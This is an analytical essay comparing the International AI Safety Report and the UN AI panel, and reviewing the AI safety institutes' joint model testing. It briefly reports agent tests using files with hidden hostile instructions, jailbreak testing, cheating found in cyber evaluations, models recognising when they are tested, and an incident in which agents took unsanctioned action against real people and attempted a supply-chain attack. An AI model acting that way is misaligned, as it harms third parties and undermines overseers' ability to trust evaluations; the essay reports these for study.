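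The institute's work on biology is the most useful to report authors, because how much AI helps a novice has been a difficult question for both series. On the institute's biology questions, people with PhDs scored 38%. The best models scored up to 60% higher than that in relative terms, which implies a score of about 61%. But answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, so the institute also asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Staff then checked some AI-written instructions in a laboratory.

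The institute's experiment provides direct evidence about one step towards a biological weapon, a danger whose extent the UN panel could not establish. It doesn't settle the question, because writing feasible instructions is easier than following them, but a few more experiments like it would greatly narrow the disagreement.

The institute has added to these findings throughout 2026. In July, UK AISI reported that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and showed that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power. Some of the apparent improvement between old and new scores may therefore come from testers allowing more computing power.

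### What happens when several institutes test one model?

The network's first joint test was small, and it is the clearest demonstration of why institutes disagree. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, including some questions that the text doesn't answer) and MMMLU (questions in fourteen languages). The table compares the three institutes on GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0, using scores from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

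| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 | How it prompted the model on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, calculated as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of the model's answer that was correct) and R is recall (the share of the correct answer that the model gave).

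The three institutes' first results on the mathematics problems differed by more than six percentage points, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that the gap came from how they had extracted the final answer and how long they had let the model reason. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

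The gap in reading comprehension scores had a different cause, and debugging could not close it. The Americans had spent more time finding instructions that got the best performance from the model, and it scored more than nine points higher in their test than in the British one. Both scores are valid, because the American one is closer to what a determined user could get from the model and the British one to what a casual user would get. The institutes concluded that testers should document these choices and report a range of scores.

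Most scores that reach an international report come from a single team. An author who saw only Singapore's first result, or only the British reading score, could not have known how much it depended on who ran the test. Governments that disagree about a model's abilities may be quoting accurate results from different tests.

#### Ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, in which it and eight other members tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual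 property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

One model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time on average and the other 74%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. Surprisingly, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

A third AI model graded the answers, and native speakers who checked its grades disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the AI judge had graded the answer as safe because of the warning. Many laboratories use AI judges because they are cheap, so published safety scores may be too favourable, particularly in languages that the developers don't speak.

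The people checking the answers also found that national law affects what counts as harm. One prompt tested whether a model would infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so reproducing the poem there would not infringe it. Better tests cannot remove this kind of disagreement, and a report should record it as a difference in law rather than in evidence.

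#### Agents

The third exercise, which the network published at its Vancouver meeting in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing hidden hostile instructions. The two agents handled an average of 46% and 23% of the tasks safely. These rates were much lower than those for conversation, though the models and tasks also differed. Human checkers disagreed with the two AI judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

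The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on computer security problems, changing one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference, but the choice of problem set made a very large one. In one set of runs, the same model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on the Intercode problem set and about 11% on Cybench, a harder set. Ministers therefore cannot interpret a claim that a model solves "most" or "hardly any" hacking problems without knowing which problems it was tested on.

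Seah and colleagues also found faults in the tests. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Elsewhere, the agents could not reach online files that anyone with a browser could open. Such faults make models look less capable than they are. The institutes found them by reading transcripts, which few developers publish.

#### Kimi K3

The British and American institutes used joint testing for something more urgent in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, after which nobody could recall them. About a week after the release, the two institutes published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was the American institute's name at the time.)

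The evaluators gave the model a foothold in a simulated company network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. The network was deliberately vulnerable and nobody was defending it. The Decoder reports that in a separate test of 41 tasks, leading American models took full control of the target program in 20, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

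No other source in this field combines that speed with that independence from the developer. But both testers were from Western governments and the developer was Chinese. CAISI had described an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, as the most capable from a Chinese developer at its release, but behind leading American models. Even if CAISI's testing is sound, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect a body that ranks countries this way of wanting a particular result. A third institute from a less involved country, such as Singapore or Kenya, would have made the assessment harder to dismiss.

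### Common methods and definitions

The members turned some of these lessons into a guide for other testers, which they completed in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks testers to decide first why they are running a test, then define exactly what they want to measure, and check that the questions measure it. It also advises them to avoid questions on which all the best models score almost perfectly, and to compare a sample of any AI judge's grades with human grades.

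The guide also addresses the disagreement over reading comprehension in the 2024 test. It recommends that testers always grade answers the same way, but whether they should also prompt every model the same way depends on their purpose. If they want to know the most a model can do, they should look for the prompts that suit it and document each change. Under that rule, the American and British scores would have been labelled as measuring different things.

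The guide is a modest start because it covers only automatically graded tests, mostly of what a model can do. It does not explain how to interpret results, test safeguards and agents, or measure how likely a model is to misbehave and how much it helps a human user. Governments most need agreement on these subjects, and the members plan to deal with agents next.

Shared definitions would help report authors at least as much as shared methods. The reports have used terms such as "loss of control" in different senses. The institutes run the tests behind these terms, so they are well placed to propose wording that both series could adopt.

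### Agreed research priorities

Experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what to research. The best-known attempt at such agreement is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. The conference's organisers included Yoshua Bengio and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Singapore Consensus builds on the International AI Safety Report and sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. It also identifies subjects on which rival companies and countries could all gain from sharing findings.

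The list was probably easy to agree on because nobody had to give anything up. It includes almost every approach to AI safety, so it doesn't tell a government what to pay for first. Institutes have some money, and they have to choose between approaches when they decide how to spend it. In February 2026, UK AISI announced that its Alignment Project, which has several partners, would fund 60 research projects and had raised a total of £27 million.

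The network has tried something narrower with the open questions about testing on its February 2026 list. By July, three members had each written about one, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore considered how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it, Canada what testers should publish, and France what to do first when time and money are short. France advises working out which decision a test will inform, and which results would change that decision, before running it. Report authors could pass their lists of evidence gaps to the network, which could divide the gaps among its members in the same way.

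### Could countries assess themselves?

Alternatively, each country could assess its own situation against a common framework, and a central body could combine the results. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of United Nations University, describes how this works in other fields. The World Health Organization uses this approach to monitor epidemic risk, the International Civil Aviation Organization uses it for air safety, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses it for nuclear risk.

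The central body writes the framework, so that every country answers the same questions. National agencies then collect the data, analyse them and report back. The central body checks the reports, asks for anything missing, and combines them into a global overview. For AI, the national agency could be a safety institute, a standards body or a ministry.

Fournier-Tombs argues that national agencies understand their own laws and needs best, and that countries take more responsibility for risks they have assessed themselves. Self-assessment would also let governments collect figures on subjects that nobody has yet studied in their countries, a gap that neither report series can fill. Repeating the assessment with the same questions would show whether a country's policies were working.

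This arrangement also has clear weaknesses. Some countries would do the work badly, late or not at all, and the central body would need enough authority to make the results comparable. Governments may also be reluctant to report their own failures. Countries can build on long-standing agreements and experienced regulators in aviation and nuclear safety, but most have neither for AI.

The method therefore suits some questions about AI better than others. Any country could report how its hospitals, schools and police use AI, what has gone wrong, and which rules it has adopted. Very few could report on what the most advanced models can do. A model also has the same abilities wherever people use it, so 193 governments have little reason to assess it separately. Fournier-Tombs suggests that the panel begin with global risks and add national assessments later, which seems right. A short voluntary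 questionnaire on incidents and public-sector use would be a sensible first step.

### What limits the institutes

Much of what the institutes learn stays confidential. Until its trends report, UK AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Even that report doesn't compare named models or developers, and it leaves out details of dangerous tasks. Some secrecy is clearly right, since nobody should publish a good test of how to make a virus. Other omissions are harder to justify. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the multilingual exercise but present the results as "Model A" and "Model B", so readers can't tell which had the weaker safeguards.

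The institutes also depend on companies for early access, which developers give voluntarily. In October 2026 the British institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" (UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). An institute that embarrasses a company may get less access to its next model. The network has mostly avoided this problem by using open-weight models in its joint tests, so it has learned least about closed models, which are usually the most capable.

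A national security mandate affects what an institute studies. UK AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and AI systems that might escape control. It has also studied persuasion, emotional dependence and productivity at work, but it offers report authors little evidence on bias or copyright. Security officials may also have reasons to withhold a result, for example if it reveals a weakness in their own country's systems.

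Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply-chain attack. The institute deserves credit for publishing this, but a report that covers the incident should treat the institute's account as it would a company's and look for an outside investigation.

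Politics can change an institute's direction quickly. The American institute was called the AI Safety Institute in 2024 and later CAISI. By October 2026 UK AISI was referring to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be the same body under a third name. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government had by then begun to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. A new name needn't change the testing, and the joint work with the UK continued under CAISI. But a report that relied heavily on one government's institute could lose its best source after an election.

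The network's membership is also narrow. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no members from Latin America. This affects test results as well as politics. No Chinese institute took part in the multilingual exercise, so a Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers by the laws and norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Members also tested Farsi, Hindi and Telugu without an institute from Iran or India. Native speakers did the testing, but they may have missed things that matter where most speakers of these languages live.

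China is the most important country missing from the network of institutes. Several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but the association has not joined the network. However, Chinese experts take part in both report series, so for now the reports can bring together evidence from bodies that don't test models with each other.

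### Which limits could rules on sharing remove?

Publication rules could remove much of the unnecessary secrecy. The Canadian institute has argued for publishing a test's purpose and methods as fully as possible, while withholding dangerous data and successful jailbreaks. The network could make such publication a condition of membership. For every finished test, an institute would publish the model's name and version, the date, the settings, the number of attempts and the score with its margin of error, and state what it had withheld. The developer could correct factual errors and ask for time to fix a flaw, but could not block publication.

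Report authors also need a way to use evidence that remains secret. Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that the International AI Safety Report had no way to include classified or proprietary data. A few people on each report's team could get security clearance, read the full results, and confirm publicly that an institute's summary was fair. Readers would still have to trust those people, but that is better than trusting only the government concerned. The institutes could also deliver their results before the reports' cut-off dates for evidence.

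Rules would help less with companies, because a developer that dislikes them can refuse to give institutes early access to its models. However, an institute needs no permission to test an open-weight model, and it can buy access to most others once they are on sale. If companies stopped giving early access, governments would lose their warning before a release, but they could still check the developer's claims afterwards.

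Sharing test materials can partly make up for the network's uneven membership. Singapore published the prompts and scoring methods from the multilingual exercise as a free toolkit, so a university in Brazil or India can repeat the tests in another language. The network could invite such teams to join the next exercise without waiting for their governments to set up institutes.

A rule on sharing cannot stop a government from classifying a result, changing its institute's priorities or closing the institute. It also would not bring China into the network, though it could make membership matter less. If the British and American institutes published enough of their Kimi K3 tests for others to repeat the safe parts, Chinese researchers could run those parts on the same model and on American models. If the scores differed, both sides could compare code and logs, as the American, British and Singaporean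 institutes did in 2024.

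## Should there be one report or several?

In the summer of 2024, Bengio's team was writing the first full International AI Safety Report while diplomats negotiated over whether the UN should have a scientific panel. That July, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held a private workshop on how the two efforts could fit together. The paper that came out of it, by Pouget and colleagues, recommended two reports from two organisations. Not all of its 24 authors agreed with every point. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped write the interim Safety Report.

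### Why one body would struggle

An ideal assessment would appear at least once a year, cover every important subject, use the latest data, include people from all over the world and convince governments. Pouget and colleagues argue that no single organisation could do all of this, because progress on one aim tends to set back another.

A report on only the most advanced AI can be quick and coherent. But many countries, including China and France as well as poorer states, worry more about missing AI's economic benefits, and they may ignore a report that leaves those benefits out. Covering them would win support, but it would also slow the work and give governments more to argue about. The UK and the United States might then complain that the wider scope was diluting the discussion of risk.

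Choosing evidence is awkward because writers who want companies' unpublished data have to deal with the companies' legal worries and rivalries. Involving officials in the writing slows scientists down, but it makes the officials more likely to accept the text.

The conflict over the role of officials is hard to resolve, because an organisation cannot both give them a say in a report's text and keep them out of it. The conflict between speed and breadth is easier to resolve, because one organisation can publish a broad report every year and short ones when something urgent happens. The UN panel did this in 2026.

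### A slow report and a fast one

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to produce a broad report every few years on AI's risks and benefits, with governments and scientists writing it together as they do at the IPCC. Each working group would cover a different subject with a suitable outside partner. They conceded that this might be too ambitious, because later bodies modelled on the IPCC have had less influence and intergovernmental organisations have become more gridlocked.

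A separate organisation would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions it addresses. The academics could then include forecasts and scenarios, which governments would probably politicise. The report would resemble the existing Safety Report, but it would involve more countries and have a permanent home, long-term funding and a lasting mandate.

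The paper advised against giving both reports to the UN, because the UN had no staff who knew advanced AI as well as the British institute did, and because the political report could compromise the independence of the scientific one. If only one process were possible, however, the paper described a scientific report led by the UN as probably the most viable option.

They also proposed trusted intermediaries to get data out of companies. A public body or non-profit would collect test results and figures on how people use AI, remove or combine the sensitive details, and pass the rest to researchers. AI safety institutes could do some of this work, though companies may be more guarded with an institute that also has regulatory powers.

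### Who could host the fast report?

Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts on competence, independence, robustness and inclusiveness. A competent host has money, contacts and expertise. An independent one draws on governments and companies without being captured by any of them. A robust one can keep working through political and commercial disputes, and an inclusive one has broad support, at the very least from the countries that build advanced AI. The ratings are relative, and Pouget and colleagues call them a starting point for further analysis.

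| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network was the natural successor, because the British institute already ran the secretariat and had close contacts with AI companies. But the network's members were young organisations, and some might have had to take staff away from testing. They also came from a small group of mostly rich and friendly countries.

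Later events support the rating for robustness, since the United States stayed in the network while refusing to support either report. But the network has narrowed its purpose to measurement, and a report on jobs or loss of control might disrupt that arrangement. China nominates an expert to the Safety Report but does not belong to the network, so moving the report to the network could make it less inclusive.

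The OECD has long produced yearly expert reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*. By 2024 it was also piloting a system for AI companies to report on how they follow a voluntary code of conduct agreed by the G7, a group of large rich democracies. The OECD's weakness is that its 38 members are mostly wealthy countries and normally have to reach consensus. China has a formal partnership with the OECD but probably could not take part as an equal.

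The International Science Council is a non-governmental organisation whose members include national academies and other scientific bodies from around the world. It has the widest reach of the three and is the least politically contentious. However, it often receives funding one project at a time, and companies might take it less seriously than a host backed by governments.

Scientists drive the work of the council's committee on Antarctic research, which lets it adapt quickly, but governments can be slow to act on what it finds. The committee's research on climate change in Antarctica is robust, yet governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

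None of the three has taken over the Safety Report. A combination might work better than any one of them. The council could own the report and appoint its chair, while the British institute and Mila continue to supply technical staff. Several governments or foundations would first have to guarantee the money for some years, because the council, unlike the current host, may not be able to pay for the report.

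### What the UN built instead

Pouget and colleagues considered another UN model, the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, and thought it would suit AI less well. Only 31 countries sit on the committee, and the General Assembly appoints its scientists. Governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. Pouget and colleagues thought this arrangement works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions about safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology.

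The UN panel on AI is much closer to this committee than to the IPCC. Governments are even less involved in it, since they neither commission its reports nor review its drafts. It also reports every year. The UN therefore chose a design close to the one the 2024 paper had advised against.

The 2024 proposal warned that a scientist-led UN report could dilute the material on AI risks and also lose the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. So far there is little sign of dilution. The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was about loss of control, a subject the proposal had reserved for the other report. In announcing the brief, the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a question of collective security as well as of how companies govern themselves.

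The fear about legitimacy is harder to assess. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, but it also left the IPCC and IPBES, where governments approve the summaries. Giving governments more control over the UN panel would therefore probably not have won US support. It might have satisfied some of the developing countries that had asked for a larger role.

Expectations of the UN had changed by May 2025, when the draft resolution called for the panel to present its findings to the Global Dialogue. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that working groups report twice a year and issue extra reports on urgent subjects, with preliminary drafts made public. A comprehensive annual report would draw on this work and appear in time for the Dialogue.

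The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also wanted to let an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. This was a good compromise, because readers would have seen the council's objections while the experts kept control of the text. The final resolution created no such council, but the panel could still invite governments to send short comments and print them in an appendix.

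### How much do the two series overlap?

| Subject | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, cyberattacks, biological misuse, loss of control, jobs and open-weight models | Covered | Covered, except for military uses |
| Technical safeguards and companies' plans for managing risk | In detail | Briefly |
| Benefits in science, health, education and farming | Largely absent | Covered |
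| Languages, bias, privacy, the environment and market concentration | Mostly left out | Covered |

The two series overlap most on advanced AI, where evidence goes out of date fastest. In 2024 the idea was for the UN to cover the whole field slowly while another body covered advanced AI quickly. Both series now cover advanced AI and are meant to appear about once a year.

The United Nations answers the charge of duplication in its FAQ by saying that the panel fills a gap "that no existing body currently addresses". It contrasts the panel's continuing work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives" but does not mention the Safety Report. The contrast is only partly fair to the Safety Report, which had appeared three times by the summer of 2026 but lacks a permanent mandate.

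#### The same people

Five of the UN panel's forty members contributed to the 2025 Safety Report: Yoshua Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, is also listed as a contributor. Mila, which helps run the Safety Report's secretariat, says several members of its community contributed to the UN panel's report.

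An overlap of five people out of forty is modest, and some of it is useful. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing experts so that each team could learn what the other was doing. Bengio's position is different because he leads both groups. He has less power at the UN, where his colleagues elected him, he shares the chair with Maria Ressa, and he cannot impose any wording. Even so, when the two reports agree about advanced AI, readers cannot treat that as agreement between two unconnected groups.

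If there is a third edition of the Safety Report, someone else should chair it. Bengio's reputation has probably helped to attract experts and companies, so replacing him would be a loss, but he could remain as an adviser. A new chair would make the two reports better checks on each other and prevent doubts about one person from damaging both.

#### The same evidence

Of the 386 references in the United Nations panel's preliminary report, three are to the Safety Report series. Two are to the 2026 edition, and the third is to the October 2025 key update. The panel cites them in eight places, on subjects including the evidence dilemma, the misuse of open models and the lack of independent safety testing.

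That is far from the overreliance on a single source that Pouget and colleagues warned might lead some governments to reject a UN report. But it can make a claim look better supported than it is. For example, the UN panel states that AI systems won gold medals in mathematics earlier than many experts had predicted, but it took this from the Safety Report. Someone who found the claim in both documents might think it had two independent sources. Officials who want confirmation should follow the references back to the original research.

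### Linking the reports without merging them

Pouget and colleagues proposed a memorandum of understanding between the two hosts, in which the UN would formally request the independent report each year and explain how it would use the findings. The hosts could also give each other observer status, meet regularly and hold joint events. The arrangement would give the UN more technical depth and the independent report more political weight.

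The paper also identifies risks in linking the two reports too closely. If one report had to wait for the other, a dispute at the UN could delay both. The teams might feel pressure to make their findings match, which would defeat much of the purpose of having two reports.

A report's quality can matter more than its formal links to the UN. The Stern Review, the UK government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, influenced the UN's work without any formal arrangement. The Safety Report has also reached the UN panel, which cites it. The UN nominates a member of the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, so it can already comment on drafts. There appears to be no published agreement on how to divide the work between the two series, and a page or two would be enough.

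The first thing to agree on is timing. Just before a new edition comes out, the latest evidence in a yearly report is about fourteen months old. Publishing two yearly reports six months apart would cut this to eight months. The length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 4 in eight months, compared with 4 to 11 in fourteen. If one report came out in February and the other in May, the latest evidence would still be eleven months old just before the next February report. The UN panel's next report is due in May 2027, so November would be a better month for the Safety Report.

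### The OECD, the EU and NeurIPS

The OECD now supplies evidence to both series. It provided four scenarios for the 2026 Safety Report, and eleven references in the United Nations panel's report are to OECD publications or tools, including a database of AI incidents and work on competition, disinformation and schools. This role suits the OECD well because a country can use its figures without accepting its authority to interpret them.

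The United Nations panel mentions the OECD's partnership on AI, the network of institutes and the summits as places where developers, governments and scientists can talk. It calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". That reasonably describes the gaps between them, but a body with a narrow subject may handle that subject better than one that has to cover everything.

The EU's scientific panel serves the regulators who enforce the AI Act, so one set of laws determines its work. It could not replace a global assessment, and countries outside the EU have no reason to let it speak for them. But when regulators can publish its alerts about new risks, the alerts would give both reports valuable evidence.

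NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, could help experts work out what they agree on, which neither report does. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani distinguishes forming consensus in this way from producing evidence and from synthesizing it. He calls the 2025 Safety Report, to which he contributed, the best synthesis available. He argues that it should remain a synthesis, because it already takes more than a hundred people many months, and that its writers could report any consensus reached elsewhere.

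Bommasani suggests a year-round working group, a conference track for papers that help build consensus, and debates with surveys before and after the conference. One subject could be which tests of AI models count as "state of the art", a phrase the EU's AI Act uses without settling the question. Another could be whether laws should single out models by the computing power used to train them. Some researchers support such thresholds, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures.

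The reports often say only that experts disagree. A well-designed survey at NeurIPS, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, could show how many researchers hold each view. But the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry, and many attendees work in that industry. Attendees also know more about testing models than about wages or biological weapons. The best use of NeurIPS would be to survey researchers on technical questions, publish the industry and academic answers separately, and let both reports cite them.

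### Would one report be better?

A single report would be simpler for governments. A small ministry now has to read about 280 pages to cover both reports, which use different definitions and dates. Having two also lets officials quote whichever finding they prefer. An official who wants to delay regulation can quote the Safety Report's statement that existing systems could not escape human control, while one who wants to speed it up can quote the UN panel's statement that the risk is growing. Both statements can be true, since the first describes the present and the second a trend, but a single report would have had to present them together.

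Several reports also compete for attention. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), including Bengio, warned that parallel efforts on AI governance could cause political interest in the summits to fade. They advised the summits to focus on advanced AI and to coordinate with the UN, for example by aligning schedules and sharing information. The Safety Report has depended on the summits for its audience, so it would suffer if ministers lost interest in them.

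A shortage of experts is a weaker argument against having two reports, since more than 2,600 people applied for the UN panel and few of its members have worked on both series. The extra work falls mainly on a few leading specialists and on the companies and institutes that both teams need to consult. The teams could reduce it by sending companies one joint set of factual questions and sharing the answers.

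One argument for having two reports is that a second team can catch mistakes and notice subjects that the first has missed. This has worked only partly so far, because the teams share sources and a chair. But each team covers subjects that the other leaves out, and the two reports serve different readers. A security official needs the detail on safeguards, while a health minister may learn more from the UN panel's account of screening for eye disease in India.

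In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani notes that parallel efforts are generally helpful even when they repeat each other, but that they may harm the formation of consensus, which aims at one collective view. Two teams can therefore usefully review the same research, but rival announcements of what the field believes would be much less helpful, and governments would pick the one they liked.

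The best reason to keep both the Safety Report and the UN panel is that either could end soon, and the world would still have the other. Nobody has announced a third edition of the report, and governments may reconsider the panel in late 2027. Keeping both is imperfect protection, because the United States withheld support from both within the same month. But they have different hosts and sources of money, so a single budget cut is unlikely to end both.

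If money or goodwill runs out and only one report can continue, it should probably be the UN panel's, as Pouget and colleagues suggested in 2024. The panel has a firmer mandate and far more countries behind it. It would then need to take over what the Safety Report does better, with a standing group on advanced AI, outside review of every draft and enough pages to explain the evidence.

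## Do the reports change what governments do?

Ministers and diplomats have often mentioned the AI reports, but there seems to be no published case of a government making a decision because of one of their findings. The best evidence of influence so far concerns how officials describe AI's risks. Older assessments of ozone and climate did affect treaties, partly because governments had already planned to make decisions once the assessments were finished.

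### What would count as influence?

Citations are the easiest evidence of influence to find, because anyone can search a law or speech for a report's name. They are also the weakest, because an official may decide first and then look for a respectable source. A citation does at least show that the official knew of the report and expected readers to respect it.

To show that a report changed how officials think, a researcher would have to know what they thought before. Interviews before and after publication could establish this, as could a series of speeches or internal papers in which an idea appears only after the report is published. The researcher would also have to show that the officials were unlikely to have got the idea elsewhere, which is hard for AI because companies, journalists and lobbyists discuss the same subjects.

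Showing that a report changed a decision takes the most evidence. Suppose a regulator plans to approve models based on tests before release. Its staff then read in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and the final rule also requires monitoring after release. An earlier draft without that requirement, together with a memo citing the finding, would be strong evidence that the report changed the rule. If the draft already included the requirement before staff read the report, the report only gave them a source to cite.

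The reports can influence a government without leaving a record, for example when a minister reads a summary and drops a bad idea. The lack of documented cases means that supporters can't yet show that the reports have had an effect, but it doesn't prove that they have had none.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

Influence should be easiest to find at the AI summits, because Bengio's team prepared each edition of the Safety Report for one of them.

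| Summit | Edition available | How the summit's main text treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Interim report | Ministers "note" its publication and look forward to the full report |
| Paris, February 2025 | First full report | No mention |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Second full report | No mention |

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which "notes" the interim report. The United States and three other countries had insisted on the same lukewarm verb for the IPCC's 1.5°C report in Katowice, though nobody seems to have fought over it in Seoul. The ministers recognised two dangers that the interim report discusses: AI that helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight. But they did not credit the report, which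 had come out only five days earlier. Governments had already raised misuse and problems of control at Bletchley, so the report probably gave the ministers only a reference to cite.

The Seoul ministers also said they would identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Agreed thresholds could have given the report real influence, because governments would have had a reason to act on evidence that a model had crossed one.

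The thresholds do not appear in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). They were already missing from a draft that Transformer's *Leaked* published before the summit. The draft is dated 30 January, the day after the first full report came out, and the final text is almost word for word the same, apart from details such as the names of the countries founding a public-interest AI platform. The report therefore had no visible effect on the last two weeks of drafting. The participants reaffirmed their commitment to create the UN panel, which would produce a future assessment, but did not mention the report they already had.

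Timing explains some of this, because diplomats rarely reopen a nearly finished text. But nominees of many of the same governments had been commenting on drafts of the report for months. Politics probably mattered more. According to Transformer, the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. In the report, however, Bengio had described the evidence on loss of control as limited and disputed.

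A year later, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced that the second edition's findings "will inform discussions" in New Delhi. The findings may have informed the sessions, but the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) mentions neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel. On security, its endorsers wrote that deepening their understanding remained important, and they recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. The Indian government also announced separate voluntary agreements on frontier AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

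Ninety countries eventually endorsed the declaration, including China and the United States, which had withheld support from both reports that same month. The declaration takes no position on disputed findings, which makes that many endorsements much easier to get.

Velasco and colleagues, including Bengio, counted the Safety Report among the summits' early achievements. That fairly describes what the summits produced, but governments can commission a report without using it.

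### Laws, codes and official guidance

The most interesting claims about legislation concern California's SB 53 and Chinese AI law, but they are second-hand, from a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised. If Chinese law does use the Safety Report's division of risks, the report influenced officials' thinking by changing how they classify risks, even if no particular rule depended on it.

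The claim about California's SB 53 would be a stronger case, because the law governs what companies must do. But the law has another obvious source, a report on frontier AI that the governor had requested from a group of experts. It came out in June 2025, three months before he signed the law. Crediting the Safety Report would require an account from the people who drafted the bill, or a provision that clearly came from the Safety Report and not from the experts' report.

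The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI poses a similar problem. Velasco and colleagues write that it built on commitments made at the summits, such as companies' promises to adopt safety frameworks, which is evidence of the summits' influence rather than the report's. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code, so ideas that appear in both the code and the report may have come directly from him.

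Official guidance is a clearer but more modest example. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* page summarises the findings and names Australia's nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and four Australian organisations that contributed. The department last updated the page in June 2026, four months after the report came out. The page puts the evidence in front of Australian officials, who must see it before it can affect what they do.

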